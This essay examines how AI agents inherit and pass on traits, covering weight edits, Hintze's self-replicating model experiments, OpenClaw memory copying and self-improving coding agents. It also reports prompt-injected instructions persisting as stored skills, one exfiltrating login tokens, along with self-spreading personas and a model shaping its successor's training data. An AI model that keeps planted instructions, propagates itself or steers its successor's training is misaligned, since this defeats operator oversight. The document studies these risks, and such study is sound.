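Without a shared shift, two siblings are further apart than parent and child. They are closer together when |*m*|² is larger than σ², meaning the children have mostly changed in the same direction. Developers fine-tune for similar purposes. For example, the descendants of multilingual models are often labelled as English only. But developers enter licences and language labels on a web page themselves, so the study is better evidence of what people do with models than of how behaviour passes from one weights file to another.

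**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Laufer and colleagues compared it to sexual reproduction and found it much rarer than the other ways of deriving a model. Copies of a merged file inherit the mixture. Merging only recombines differences that already exist between the parents. If the parents have weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the first contributes a share *a*, the merged weights are *aW*₁ + (1 − *a*)*W*₂, so merging two exact copies of *W* gives *W* again.

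**Direct edits** used to be impractical because people can't interpret a model's billions of weights. In November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described edits made by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The edit repaired a known fault, and the models in the research were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*.

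In the preprint that The Rio Times describes, a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights file. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In most sessions the model withdrew its edit, and three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. A copy of an improved file would inherit the gain, but each session started from the original weights, so gains could not build up from one session to the next. By late November, nobody had independently replicated the experiment.

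**Copying errors** are the closest parallel to mutations in DNA. A single wrong bit can have a large effect or almost none, depending on which bit it is. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, an error in the lowest bit changes a weight by less than 1%, while an error in the highest bit of the exponent can multiply a small weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

*LM-Fix* (2025) describes a method that detects nearly all single-bit errors in a model's weights. The few it missed were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports experiments that flipped random bits in a 125-million-parameter model at a rate of three in ten thousand. In the worst trial, perplexity reached 6,442, equivalent to guessing evenly among 6,442 tokens. If most errors do almost nothing and a few ruin the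 model, not many will change an agent's habits and still leave it working.

An error also has to be in the stored file for the next copy to inherit it. Errors in a running machine's memory disappear when a new agent loads the file again. Operators can catch damaged files by comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents. Accidental mutation of weights files is therefore rare and easy to prevent.

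### Sampling errors as mutations

Random sampling does not change an ordinary weights file. Hintze built a system where sampling does have heritable effects, because each model's output serves as the plan for its offspring.

Each organism in the system is a very small language model with a text string that Hintze calls its genome. The string is a program that builds a new model and trains it to output the same string. The surrounding software samples a string from that model and uses it to build the next generation. If the model outputs a wrong character, the offspring's genome contains the error. The software runs the organisms in isolation, without network access, and stops offspring from copying their parent's weights file.

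In an early test, Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. The three samples contained 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. All the others failed, because nearly any error in program code breaks the program. Hintze then added about a thousand characters of comments, which the program carries but does not run. One offspring had "evs." instead of "ever" in a comment and still worked. All 20 of its offspring had the same error, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

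The main experiment tested whether selection could improve such a replicator. Hintze designed an ancestor that copied itself poorly, so that only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its training settings came from 48 short lines in which an error would change the training slightly without stopping the program. The population held 100 organisms, each with the same computing budget. Each organism used part of its budget to train itself and the rest to produce offspring, and the software drew the next 100 organisms at random from all the offspring. An organism could therefore leave more descendants either by copying itself accurately, so that more of its offspring worked, or by using less computation for training, so that it could produce more offspring.

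The population nearly failed at first, with only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms working in generations 1 to 3. By generation 16, the share of exact copies among a working organism's offspring had risen to 92%.

Two mutations account for the rise. Each deleted a line break and so disabled two of the 48 lines. The first made the model slightly larger, and the organism carrying it made exact copies in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 2 of 24 for the ancestor. The second made the model learn faster, which raised the rate to 21 of 25. All 88 working organisms in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

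The outcome depends heavily on the rule for choosing parents. In an earlier run, Hintze's software chose them by speed of replication alone. A mutant that barely trained its model was extremely fast and took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population ended in generation 18.

### Three long lineages

Hintze also followed three lineages, each carrying different content, over many more steps to see what happens to parts of a genome that selection doesn't act on. At each step, several offspring competed and the best working one replaced the parent, even if it was worse.

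| Content | What selection favoured | Selected trait | Unselected content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short story by Ambrose Bierce | Accurate, cheap copying | Computing cost per copy fell more than 20,000-fold | The story lost its title, many words changed, and it shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes |
| 100 facts in question-and-answer form | Accurate, cheap copying | No improvement | After 300 steps, 26 fact lines had changed and the model answered 84 questions correctly instead of 100 |
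| A controller for a simple game | Game score only | Score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps | The cost of a copy doubled, and the part that varies the controller became less versatile |

In the game, an agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. A blind spot between its sensors made the two sizes look alike at a single glance, so the agent had to remember what it had seen to play well. The best possible controller without memory scores 77.5%, and the lineage passed that level within eight steps.

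The controller adapted quickly because Hintze had arranged for most of the variation to fall on it. The ancestor trained its language model to predict the controller's 64 letters with low confidence and the rest of the genome with near certainty. An offspring differed from its parent in about four of those 64 letters, while on average 16 of 20 offspring matched the parent exactly in the rest of the genome. When Hintze used an ordinary program instead of the language model to mutate the controller, under the same selection rule, the controller improved at about the same speed. The language model worked as a source of mutations but had no apparent advantage over the simpler program.

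Hintze concludes that traits under selection adapt and the rest drift. The changes to the unselected facts fit the usual meaning of genetic drift, in an extreme form because each generation passes through a single organism. However, selection for better copying achieved nothing in the lineage with the facts, because only one of its 601 tested offspring developed a different model, which left selection few variants to favour. The deletions that shortened the story also reduced the resources needed to make later copies, so chance may not fully explain why they persisted.

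### When the weights are the genome

The genome experiments avoid the exact copying of weights that makes fresh restarts uniform. In another of Hintze's experiments, offspring inherit their parent's weights directly, which is closer to a real restart. The model outputs a program that copies the weights and randomly changes a few of them. Errors in sampling this program can affect how one offspring turns out, but only changes to the weights pass to later generations.

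The ancestor had 10,761 weights. Its output also included a controller for the block-catching game, which handled 40 of 80 trials correctly. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Organisms with better game scores were more likely to become parents, and those whose program failed could not.

If each weight mutates independently with probability *p*, a copy has on average 10,761*p* mutated weights, and the chance that it has none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁷⁶¹. For the ancestors, this gives:

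| Mutation rate per weight | Expected mutated weights per copy | Copies with no mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 72% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 97% |

Even at the highest mutation rate, the typical copy had only about one changed weight. The populations still adapted poorly. Average accuracy among working organisms rose from 50% to between 57 and 60% and then stalled. The share of working organisms fell over time, and faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out.

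Biologists call this kind of collapse a mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection removes them. The copying program took up 1,430 of the 2,030 bytes in the ancestor's output, so a mutation that changed the output was more likely to damage the program than to improve the controller. In the successful game lineage, by contrast, most of the variation was in the controller.

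Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate escaped extinction because they stopped mutating. In each, a small error arose independently and disabled the step that changes the weights, and for 20 generations every offspring had the same weights as its parent.

Non-mutating copies spread because they lose no offspring to new mutations. Suppose a fraction *u* of a mutating organism's offspring have a fatal mutation. A non-mutating organism with the same game score then leaves 1/(1 − *u*) times as many working offspring. With *u* = 0.1, the ratio of its descendants to the mutating organism's grows about 1.11-fold each generation and nearly 200-fold over 50 generations.

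A useful mutation could more than make up for losing a tenth of an organism's offspring, because under Hintze's scoring rule one more correct trial raised its chance of becoming a parent by 20%. But the stalled accuracy suggests that useful mutations had become rare, while harmful ones affected every generation. Selection favoured avoiding the immediate loss, even though this ended any chance of later improvement.

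Biologists see selection for lower mutation rates in organisms too, but chance and the resources that accurate copying takes keep the rates above zero. Software has no such lower limit. Evolution can continue under exact copying if new designs keep arriving by another route, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, proves that under certain conditions exact copying even helps fitness reach its maximum.

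Hintze tried to keep variation going by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, so that they left no offspring. All 80 populations under this rule died out, 20 at each mutation rate. Some went through mutational meltdown, and others had too few offspring that differed from their parents. The second outcome follows from the figures in the table, since at the lowest rate only about three of 100 new organisms would carry any mutation. In about 4% of generations none would, and the population would then die out even if no mutation were harmful.

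### What carries over to large models

Hintze's results come from a single-author preprint. The models in these experiments had between about ten thousand and 1.2 million parameters, so the largest was about 60,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 70B. They had learned little except how to copy themselves. In a separate experiment, a pretrained model with 0.6 billion parameters used its own outputs to train a child model. The improvement to 92% comes from one population, and each of the three long lineages ran once. The experiment on inherited weights is better supported because it used 400 populations, but it tested one kind of random mutation and a narrow range of designs.

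Every part of the environment was also designed. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the genomes and the surrounding software and ran the experiments, and Hintze reviewed the work. The software trained the models, chose the parents and supplied the computing power. Hintze set up the inherited-weights ancestor so that it would copy reliably and most of its mutants would still work. Meltdown under these favourable conditions makes evolution by blind changes to weights look difficult, but Hintze leaves open whether a better-designed system could avoid it.

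Copying a large model's weights file normally involves no mutation, so a lineage of fresh restarts begins in the same state that Hintze's twelve frozen populations reached. It varies only when a person or a program changes the file or the seed prompt. These changes can be deliberate, such as fine-tuning or a new instruction, or accidental, as when a hosting provider switches to a compressed version whose effects on behaviour nobody has checked.

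Suppose the company keeps three weights files (the original, a 4-bit version and a fine-tuned version) and has written four seed prompts. Fresh restarts can then produce at most twelve kinds of agent, even if the company runs thousands of them. If it keeps copying the agents that perform best, one kind may replace all the others. Selection then can't change the fleet any further until someone changes a file or a prompt.

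## Copies that inherit memory, tools and context

A company that copies its agents' runtime state can get varied agents without new weights or prompts, because agents that do different work build up different notes. How much these differences affect a copy's behaviour depends on what the operator saves, what the software loads and how the model responds to the loaded text.

### Copying an agent made of text files

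OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's computer and messaging apps. The steps of copying an OpenClaw agent are easy to follow because the program stores most of the agent's acquired state as plain text. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project. By late April 2026, it had more than 360,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026).

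Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers used them and tried to make them fail. They describe the files that set up each agent:

| File | Content | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions | Every turn |
| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and limits | Every turn |
| IDENTITY.md and USER.md | The agent's name and self-description; facts about the user | Every turn |
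| TOOLS.md | Notes on local tools | Every turn |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Checklist for regular check-ins | Every turn |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term facts, preferences and decisions | Every turn, but only in private sessions |
| Daily logs, one file per date | Running notes | The two latest dates at the start of a session; older ones through a search |

The agent can rewrite all of these files, including its own operating instructions in AGENTS.md. That file starts as part of the seed prompt, but the agent's edits to it are runtime state, which a fresh restart discards.

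According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Memory*, the model "only 'remembers' what gets written to disk". This matters when a conversation becomes too long for the context window and OpenClaw compresses the older part. Shortly before compressing it, OpenClaw runs an extra turn that prompts the agent to write down anything worth keeping. This "memory flush" turns context that is about to disappear into files that a copy can inherit. It happens only once per round of compression, so it can miss anything that comes up between the flush and the compression.

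Suppose the company runs its maintenance agent on OpenClaw and makes a full-state copy at noon on 1 October.

1. The operator pauses the agent so that no file changes halfway through, then saves the files in the table. The copy also needs the transcript of the current conversation. OpenClaw keeps transcripts in files of their own, according to *OpenClaw Memory System Research*, a set of notes on the program's code. Scheduled jobs, access tokens and any programs the agent has installed have to come along too, so the simplest method is to copy the whole disk.
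2. A second machine starts OpenClaw with the same model. The software puts the text files and the transcript into the context window, and the model computes a new key-value cache from them.
3. The copy takes its next step from the middle of the parent's task.

The copy's only record of its past is the text it inherits. If yesterday's log contains the line "I promised Dana the fix by Friday", the copy will most likely treat the promise as its own, because the log doesn't show which machine wrote it. The parent also learns about the previous month by reading the files whenever it starts a new session. Neither agent can easily recognise a note that someone else has edited or planted.

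A parent and its copy diverge at the first token they sample differently, and outside events soon add more differences. By default, OpenClaw starts a turn every 30 minutes in which the agent works through HEARTBEAT.md. At 12:30, both agents may check the same mailbox and answer the same customer. Each then records its own version of events, so the two machines hold different logs for the same date. By evening, the parent may have a note about a database fault and the copy a note about an expired certificate. A later copy of either agent will inherit only that agent's note.

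The separation is not guaranteed, however. Howell (2026) notes in an unofficial guide that users can move the memory files between machines, keep them in the version-control system Git or sync them through Dropbox. If the company syncs the two folders, each agent keeps receiving what the other learns.

### Why this inheritance is called Lamarckian

A full-state copy inherits changes the original agent acquired while running, as when the company's agent passes on its habit of skipping the test suite. In the early nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that animals inherit in this way, so a giraffe that stretched its neck to reach leaves would have young with longer necks. Animals generally don't, because exercise or injury doesn't change the DNA in eggs and sperm.

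The term describes how a trait reaches the next generation, not whether it becomes common. Selection can act on acquired traits as well as on mutations, because Lewontin's conditions require that differences pass from parent to offspring, whatever their origin.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, argues that Lamarckian inheritance, in which descendants receive what their ancestors acquired, helps attackers. A malicious instruction hidden in a document normally affects an agent for one session, and a reset removes it. If the agent writes the instruction into its memory, every descendant that inherits the memory also gets the instruction, even if selection doesn't favor it. The survey also describes a "capability ratchet", in which descendants rarely give up a tool or permission that an ancestor acquired.

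This argument works for a single lineage but needs a qualification for a population. If one agent in ten has a planted note and the company makes one full-state copy of each, one copy in ten has the note. The note becomes more common only if agents that have it are copied more often, if agents share their memories, or by chance. Mutations in eggs also pass to offspring without selection. But heritable changes enter agents more easily, since any document an agent reads might add to its memory, and an attacker can choose the change.

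The survey measured whether attacks persist in an agent, but didn't test whether copies inherit them. Lin and colleagues ran 40 attacks three times each on OpenClaw and on Hermes, a similar program, using GPT-5 in both. Hermes regularly reviews its recent conversations and turns them into skills, small programs it can run later. In one case, a document with a hidden instruction led it to write a script that checked login tokens and also sent them to an outside address. All 40 attacks became stored skills this way. When the attacks were submitted through the process for installing outside skills, a security scanner blocked one of the 40, although the survey's conclusion gives a different figure, five of eight. OpenClaw stored none of the attacks because it queued each proposed addition for the user to approve.

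These results are good evidence that planted content can outlast the session in which it arrives. Lin and colleagues did not test whether copies of the affected agents behaved differently, so inheritance is an inference from how Hermes stores its skills. A full-state copy would include the skill files and could presumably run them. The survey's warning that a 1% loss of safety per generation compounds to about 40% after 50 generations also comes from a calculation (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39), not from measurements of inherited drift.

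OpenClaw's perfect score also has a narrow scope. The attacks on it went through plugin installation, and the survey describes a set-up in which a plugin stores memories as structured data. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study instead kept their memories in text files they could edit freely. An approval queue for plugins would not stop an agent from copying a planted instruction into such a file.

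### Handing over a summary, a searchable store or code

If a copy inherits a summary of the original agent's notes, what the summary includes is decided at the moment of copying. The copy reads the same summary each time, and anything left out is lost unless the original notes survive elsewhere.

With retrieval, the copy can inherit every note but reads only those that a search returns. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of systems with several agents, express the difference as

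*c*ₜ = φ(*x*ₜ, *m*ₜ).

Here *m*ₜ is the stored memory at step *t*, *x*ₜ is what the agent observes, and *c*ₜ is the context that the search function φ selects. The model acts on *c*ₜ, so two copies with identical stores can behave differently if their searches return different notes. An inherited note may have no effect for months, until a task matches it.

A designer can instead pass on code and discard the conversation that produced it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a population of coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving the change is beneficial, but Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test.

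The population starts with one agent that has a command-line tool and a simple file editor. In each of 80 rounds, the software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code to create a new agent. The software then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The weights of the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stay the same, so a parent can pass on what it learns from its failures only by writing it into code.

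The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The inherited improvements included an editor that could replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and a routine that tried several solutions and had a model choose the best. Scores improved less when the original agent wrote all the changes, or when the researchers kept no archive and always modified the newest working agent. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestry included two drops in score, which suggests a weak agent can still be a useful ancestor.

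*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how later systems have changed what the software selects and when it changes the code. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a measure based on clades, groups of an ancestor and all its descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, so the new tools are part of its runtime state.

### Sharing experience between lineages

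Each new agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine has one parent, so a useful tool invented in one branch can't reach another. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, tested a system without this barrier. It selects two parents at a time, ranking each agent by

score = α√ν,

where α is its success rate on coding tasks and ν measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from those of its four most similar agents. Each parent contributes a record of the changes to its code, an attempt at a task it could not solve, the log of that attempt and the result. A model reads both parents' records and suggests changes for each agent, which then revises its own code.

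Weng and colleagues compared this with a single-parent system that followed the design of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Measure | Single parent, no sharing | Two parents, shared records |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Best score on Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Earlier agents that contributed to the best SWE-bench agent | 9 | 17 |
| Key tools in the best SWE-bench agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |
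| Average rounds needed to repair a planted fault | 5.0 | 1.4 |

The single-parent system scored higher than the 50.0% reported in the original work because Weng and colleagues ran it with newer models. For a fair comparison, they gave both systems the same models and let each produce the same number of agents.

The figures support the idea that agents improve faster when they can use experience from other lineages. In the single-parent system, other branches had already developed the four tools that the best agent lacked, but that agent had no way to get them. In the repair tests, the faulty agent had a working partner whose records could guide the fix. This makes the result less surprising, but sharing would help in the same way in practice.

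The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inheriting more information, because sharing both gives the model more text to read and brings in a second lineage, and either could explain the gain. The two-parent system also uses a different rule for choosing parents. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000, and the main comparison gives one score per method, so chance may account for part of the gap. In both systems the new agent starts with revised code, and neither system gives it the parent's whole context.

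To isolate the effect of how much copies inherit, a researcher could make three groups of copies from the same parents. One group would get only the code, another the code and a summary, and the third the code and the full logs. Benchmark scores would show which copies perform best, but not whether they resemble their own parents.

### Testing whether acquired differences pass to copies

Plant breeders can test whether a difference between plants is heritable by growing several cuttings of each plant in the same field. If cuttings from one plant resemble one another more than they resemble cuttings from other plants, the cuttings have inherited the difference.

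A similar test works for agents. Take several parents that have the same weights and seed prompt but have done different work. Make several copies of each by the method under study, and test them straight away on the same tasks, as for retention. The behaviour of copy *j* of parent *i* is then

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, *a*ᵢ is the effect of having parent *i*, and *e*ᵢⱼ is everything else, mainly sampling noise. The share of the variance that lies between parents is

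between-parent share = Var(*a*) / [Var(*a*) + Var(*e*)].

The following numbers are invented. The company makes two copies of each of three agents and records how often each copy skips the test suite in 100 trial merges.

| Parent | First copy | Second copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 70% |

The two copies in each row have a variance of 200, in squared percentage points. The three means have a variance of 400, but this includes some noise. Averaging two copies halves the noise variance to 100, so the estimated variance between parents is 400 − 100 = 300. The total variance is 300 + 200 = 500, so the between-parent share is 300/500 = 0.6 and the within-parent share is 0.4.

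Fresh restarts serve as the control. The company can assign two of them to each parent in its records, but they inherit nothing from that parent, so the true share is 0. Estimates will scatter around 0, and some will be negative. A share well above 0 would mean that restarts assigned to the same parent have something else in common. For example, they may have read that parent's comments on the tickets or run on the same busy server.

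The example is far too small for a real test. With three parents and two copies each, the standard error of a share of 0.6 is about 0.45, so the data can't rule out a true share of 0. With twenty parents and five copies each, the standard error falls to about 0.1.

Short tests make inheritance look weaker than it is. In the example, each copy does 100 trial merges, and chance accounts for only about 21 of the 200 units of variance within parents. With ten merges per copy, chance would account for about 213 units, and the expected share would fall to about 0.43 even though the copies had inherited just as much.

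The parents also need identical weights. Of the six agents in Shapira and colleagues' study, four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Copies of these six would differ partly because of their models, and the test would wrongly count the effect of the model as inherited experience.

The between-parent share differs from retention. Suppose the copies in the example had *r* = 1, and a summary would reduce this to 0.5. Each parent's deviation would then be half as large in its copies, which would cut the variance between parents to a quarter, from 300 to 75. If the variance within parents stayed at 200, the share would be 75/275, or about 0.27.

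The share can also fail to show any inheritance. If all the company's agents have learned to skip the suite equally often, there is no variance between parents, even if every copy inherits the habit in full. Retention would show this inheritance because it compares the copies with the launch value. The share is more useful for predicting the response to selection, which depends on differences between parents.

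Once a test has found an inherited difference, swapping files can locate its source. The company could give new copies of agent A the MEMORY.md file from agent C. If those copies skip the suite about 70% of the time, as C's own copies do, that file is probably the source of the habit.

### What makes copies less faithful

Shapira and colleagues found agents' memory "fairly unreliable" from one session to the next, even without copying. They did not measure the loss, but OpenClaw's design suggests several ways a copy with the right files can still behave differently from its parent.

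Summaries tend to lose exceptions. The parent's notes might recommend skipping the test suite for everything except payment code. If the summary omits the exception, the copy will also skip the tests for payment code, where they matter most. Length limits can have a similar effect. By default, OpenClaw cuts each file it loads every turn to 20,000 characters. If MEMORY.md is longer, the full file stays on disk, but the model sees only part of it. The parent has the same limit, but its current conversation may still contain the missing part.

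A copy may fail to retrieve inherited logs because of the date. Under OpenClaw's standard instructions, an agent reads the logs for the current day and the day before. If the company saves an agent on 1 October and starts the copy on 10 October, the copy looks for logs from 9 and 10 October and finds neither. The earlier logs are still on disk, but the copy has to search for them, and its search terms may not match the note it needs. MEMORY.md also loads only in private sessions, so someone who tests the copy in a group chat could wrongly conclude that it has not inherited its parent's long-term memory.

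Tools can stop working if the operator copies only the text files. Shapira and colleagues had to install the software for their agents' browser and email tools by hand. A copy on a new machine would read about these tools in TOOLS.md, but that file contains only notes, not the software. Scripts can also fail if a folder has a different name or a token is valid on only one machine. The copy may then find another way to do the job and record it in its notes, which then differ from its parent's because of the move.

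A changed environment can make an accurate note misleading. Suppose an agent has noted that it skips a test suite because the test server is slow. If the company replaces the server before starting the copy, the copy may inherit the habit and skip the suite, even though it now runs in two minutes. If the copy instead notices the faster server and runs the suite, a tester could wrongly conclude that it failed to inherit the habit. Testing parent and copy in the same environment avoids this confusion.

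More complex environments may also make inheritance harder. In *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, Robol and Giorgini (2026) describe their prototype, which writes new goals and actions for itself in a simulated world and keeps only those that work. They report that behavioural inheritance and robustness became a problem as the environment grew more complex, but give no figures.

Changing the model can also change the effect of inherited material. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from their SWE-bench run and replaced its underlying model. The inherited code raised the score from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini, and from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same code therefore produced a gain about four times as large with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An operator who moves an agent's files to a newer model can't assume that the agent's habits will carry over at the same strength.

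## Traits passed on through prompts and training data

The effect of a prompt depends on the model that receives it, as does the effect of inherited code. The company's two-page seed prompt is about 1,000 tokens long and can hold 17,000 bits at up to 17 bits per token, so capacity hardly limits how many personas a prompt can call up. The prompt retrieves behaviour the model has already learned, much as a short shelf mark retrieves a whole book from a library. The same prompt may therefore produce different behaviour in another model, but a copy that runs on its parent's weights file has the same learned behaviour to draw on.

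*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Blank et al., 2026) took measurements inside models and found that a prompt that gives a model a trait has nearly the same effect as adding one list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the values the model computes as it reads. Separately trained models arrange those values differently, so the same words can shift them in different directions in two models.

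In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person. They varied 57 attributes across seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A persona's effects could be regular enough to predict a model's answers to new questions, but patterns learned from one model helped little or not at all in predicting another's answers.

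*The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for behaviour in three games. Each persona's score measured how closely its pattern of behaviour in one game correlated with its patterns in the others. A "confident, decisive" persona scored 0.73 on a LLaMA model and −0.15 on GPT-OSS, so the same prompt produced consistent behaviour on one model but not on the other. Five personas had positive scores on all three models tested. Scores were almost unrelated to human ratings of how specific each prompt was, so clearer writing might not have helped.

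### Personas that spread as text

In 2025, ChatGPT users spread characters from one account to another by sharing text. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) calls them "spiral personas" because the characters often wrote about spirals. Many claimed to be self-aware and encouraged users to "awaken" more of them. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, shortly after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March.

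Users shared two kinds of text. A "seed" was a short prompt meant to bring out a persona of this general type. A "spore" was a larger set of material that defined a specific persona so that it could reappear in a new chat or on another model. A seed corresponds to a seed prompt, and a spore to a partial handoff. Some users also published long manifestos with the stated aim of getting them into the training data of later models.

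When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half worked. Most large models could continue an existing persona, but the vast majority of the cases she found had started on GPT-4o. Activity fell in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. The seeds were still online, so the drop fits the idea that these personas needed suitable weights as well as the right prompts.

Lopez collected her cases by hand from hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Her cases are good evidence that such texts circulated, but they can't show how often a seed worked or how many people tried one. A reader of the post objected that any explanation of how the texts spread has to include what users believed. Someone who thinks a conscious being needs help has a reason to share its messages, so people's choices influenced which texts others copied.

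### Training a persona into new weights

A persona that depends on suitable weights could spread further if someone changed the weights to suit it. The group behind *The Artificial Self* (2026), which is about what an AI system's "self" could be, tested this in a four-step experiment and reported the results on an online forum.

1. The group took a persona prompt from Reddit, which tells the model that its purpose is "becoming" rather than serving. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations that suited the persona. The resulting model was the parent.
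2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explained fine-tuning to the parent and asked what a successor should preserve. Sonnet turned the answers into a specification with 7 types of user, 10 topics, 10 behaviours, 16 terms and 8 things to avoid.
3. Sonnet played the users in 50 new conversations based on this specification, and the parent wrote the replies.
4. The group fine-tuned an unmodified GPT-4o on these 50 conversations alone. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the same text.

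The main test left out the persona prompt. Each model rated seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to +2, and its preference for the persona was the persona's rating minus the average rating of the other six.

| Model | Training conversations | Preference without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-4o | None | −1.08 |
| Parent (GPT-4o) | 224 from the researchers | +0.88 |
| Offspring (GPT-4o) | 50 from the parent | +1.38 |
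| Unmodified Llama | None | +0.25 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | The same 50 | +0.42 |

The offspring's retention is *r* = (1.38 + 1.08) / (0.88 + 1.08) ≈ 1.26, so it preferred the persona more strongly than its parent did. It gave the persona the highest possible rating, +2.00, while the parent gave it +1.50 and unmodified GPT-4o gave it −0.50. The average of the other six ratings stayed near 0.6 for all three models, so the training did not simply make the model rate every description higher. Llama's preference rose by only 0.17, compared with 2.46 for GPT-4o. The group attributes the smaller rise to Llama having to learn from replies in another model's style.

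In a second test, the parent received its persona prompt and two answers to each of 50 questions, and had to pick its own. A score near 50% means it could not tell the answers apart.

| Source of the other answer | Parent chose its own answer |
|---|---|
| The parent itself, with the prompt | 52% |
| Offspring, with the prompt | 58% |
| Fine-tuned Llama, with the prompt | 52% |
| Unmodified GPT-4o, with the prompt | 22% |
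| The parent itself, without the prompt | 96% |
| Offspring, without the prompt | 98% |
| Unmodified GPT-4o, without the prompt | 100% |

The prompt and the weights carried different parts of the persona. The prompt supplied the recognisable manner. When the parent's own weights were run without it, the prompted parent rejected 96% of the answers. The weights supplied a preference for the persona that remained without the prompt, and they also affected how the prompt worked. The parent rejected 22% of the answers from unmodified GPT-4o with the prompt, so it could detect a difference between the two models' answers but still usually identified GPT-4o's as its own. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on the 50 conversations, the difference was too small to detect.

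The evidence is thin. Each preference score comes from four trials, and the recognition test relies on a model as judge. The group rewrote the judge's instructions after it favoured exaggerated answers and chose the fine-tuned Llama over the parent 74% of the time. With 50 questions, a result of 58% is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 71%. Without a score for unmodified Llama given the same prompt, we can't tell whether fine-tuning contributed to Llama's 52%.

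The experiment suggests how the company's agent could pass on traits that a fresh restart would usually lose. If the company fine-tunes its model on the agent's September logs, every fresh restart from the fine-tuned weights could begin with the habit of skipping tests.

### Teaching a model from nothing

Fine-tuning starts with weights that already hold most of what the parent knows. Hintze tested how much a child can learn from its parent if it starts with random weights instead. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a pretrained model with 0.6 billion parameters. Hintze first fine-tuned it to output a genome, which in this experiment was a program that samples text from the parent and trains a child on that text. The child learned to match the parent's probabilities for every possible next token in the text. It also trained on the genome at regular intervals.

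Once the child had trained on about 1 billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote were working programs, and many were exact copies. Its general abilities came more slowly. After 2 billion tokens, it had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks. For example, if guessing scored 25% on a test and the parent scored 55%, recovering a third of the margin would mean a score of 35%.

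The child saw the genome, a single text, repeatedly. The parent's knowledge was spread across everything it might write, so a sample of its output included only some of that knowledge. The child did better on facts that the parent was most confident about, and its predictions matched the parent's less closely on text unlike the parent's samples.

More training might not close the gap. One curve fitted to the data levels off at a recovery of 0.41 ± 0.09, but a straight line fits equally well. Training a child on 2 billion tokens took about two days on a rented H200 processor and cost $100 to $200. The parent's original training used about 36 trillion tokens, 18,000 times as many. Hintze measured only the first generation of children but expects each further generation to lose more.

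### How retraining reduces diversity

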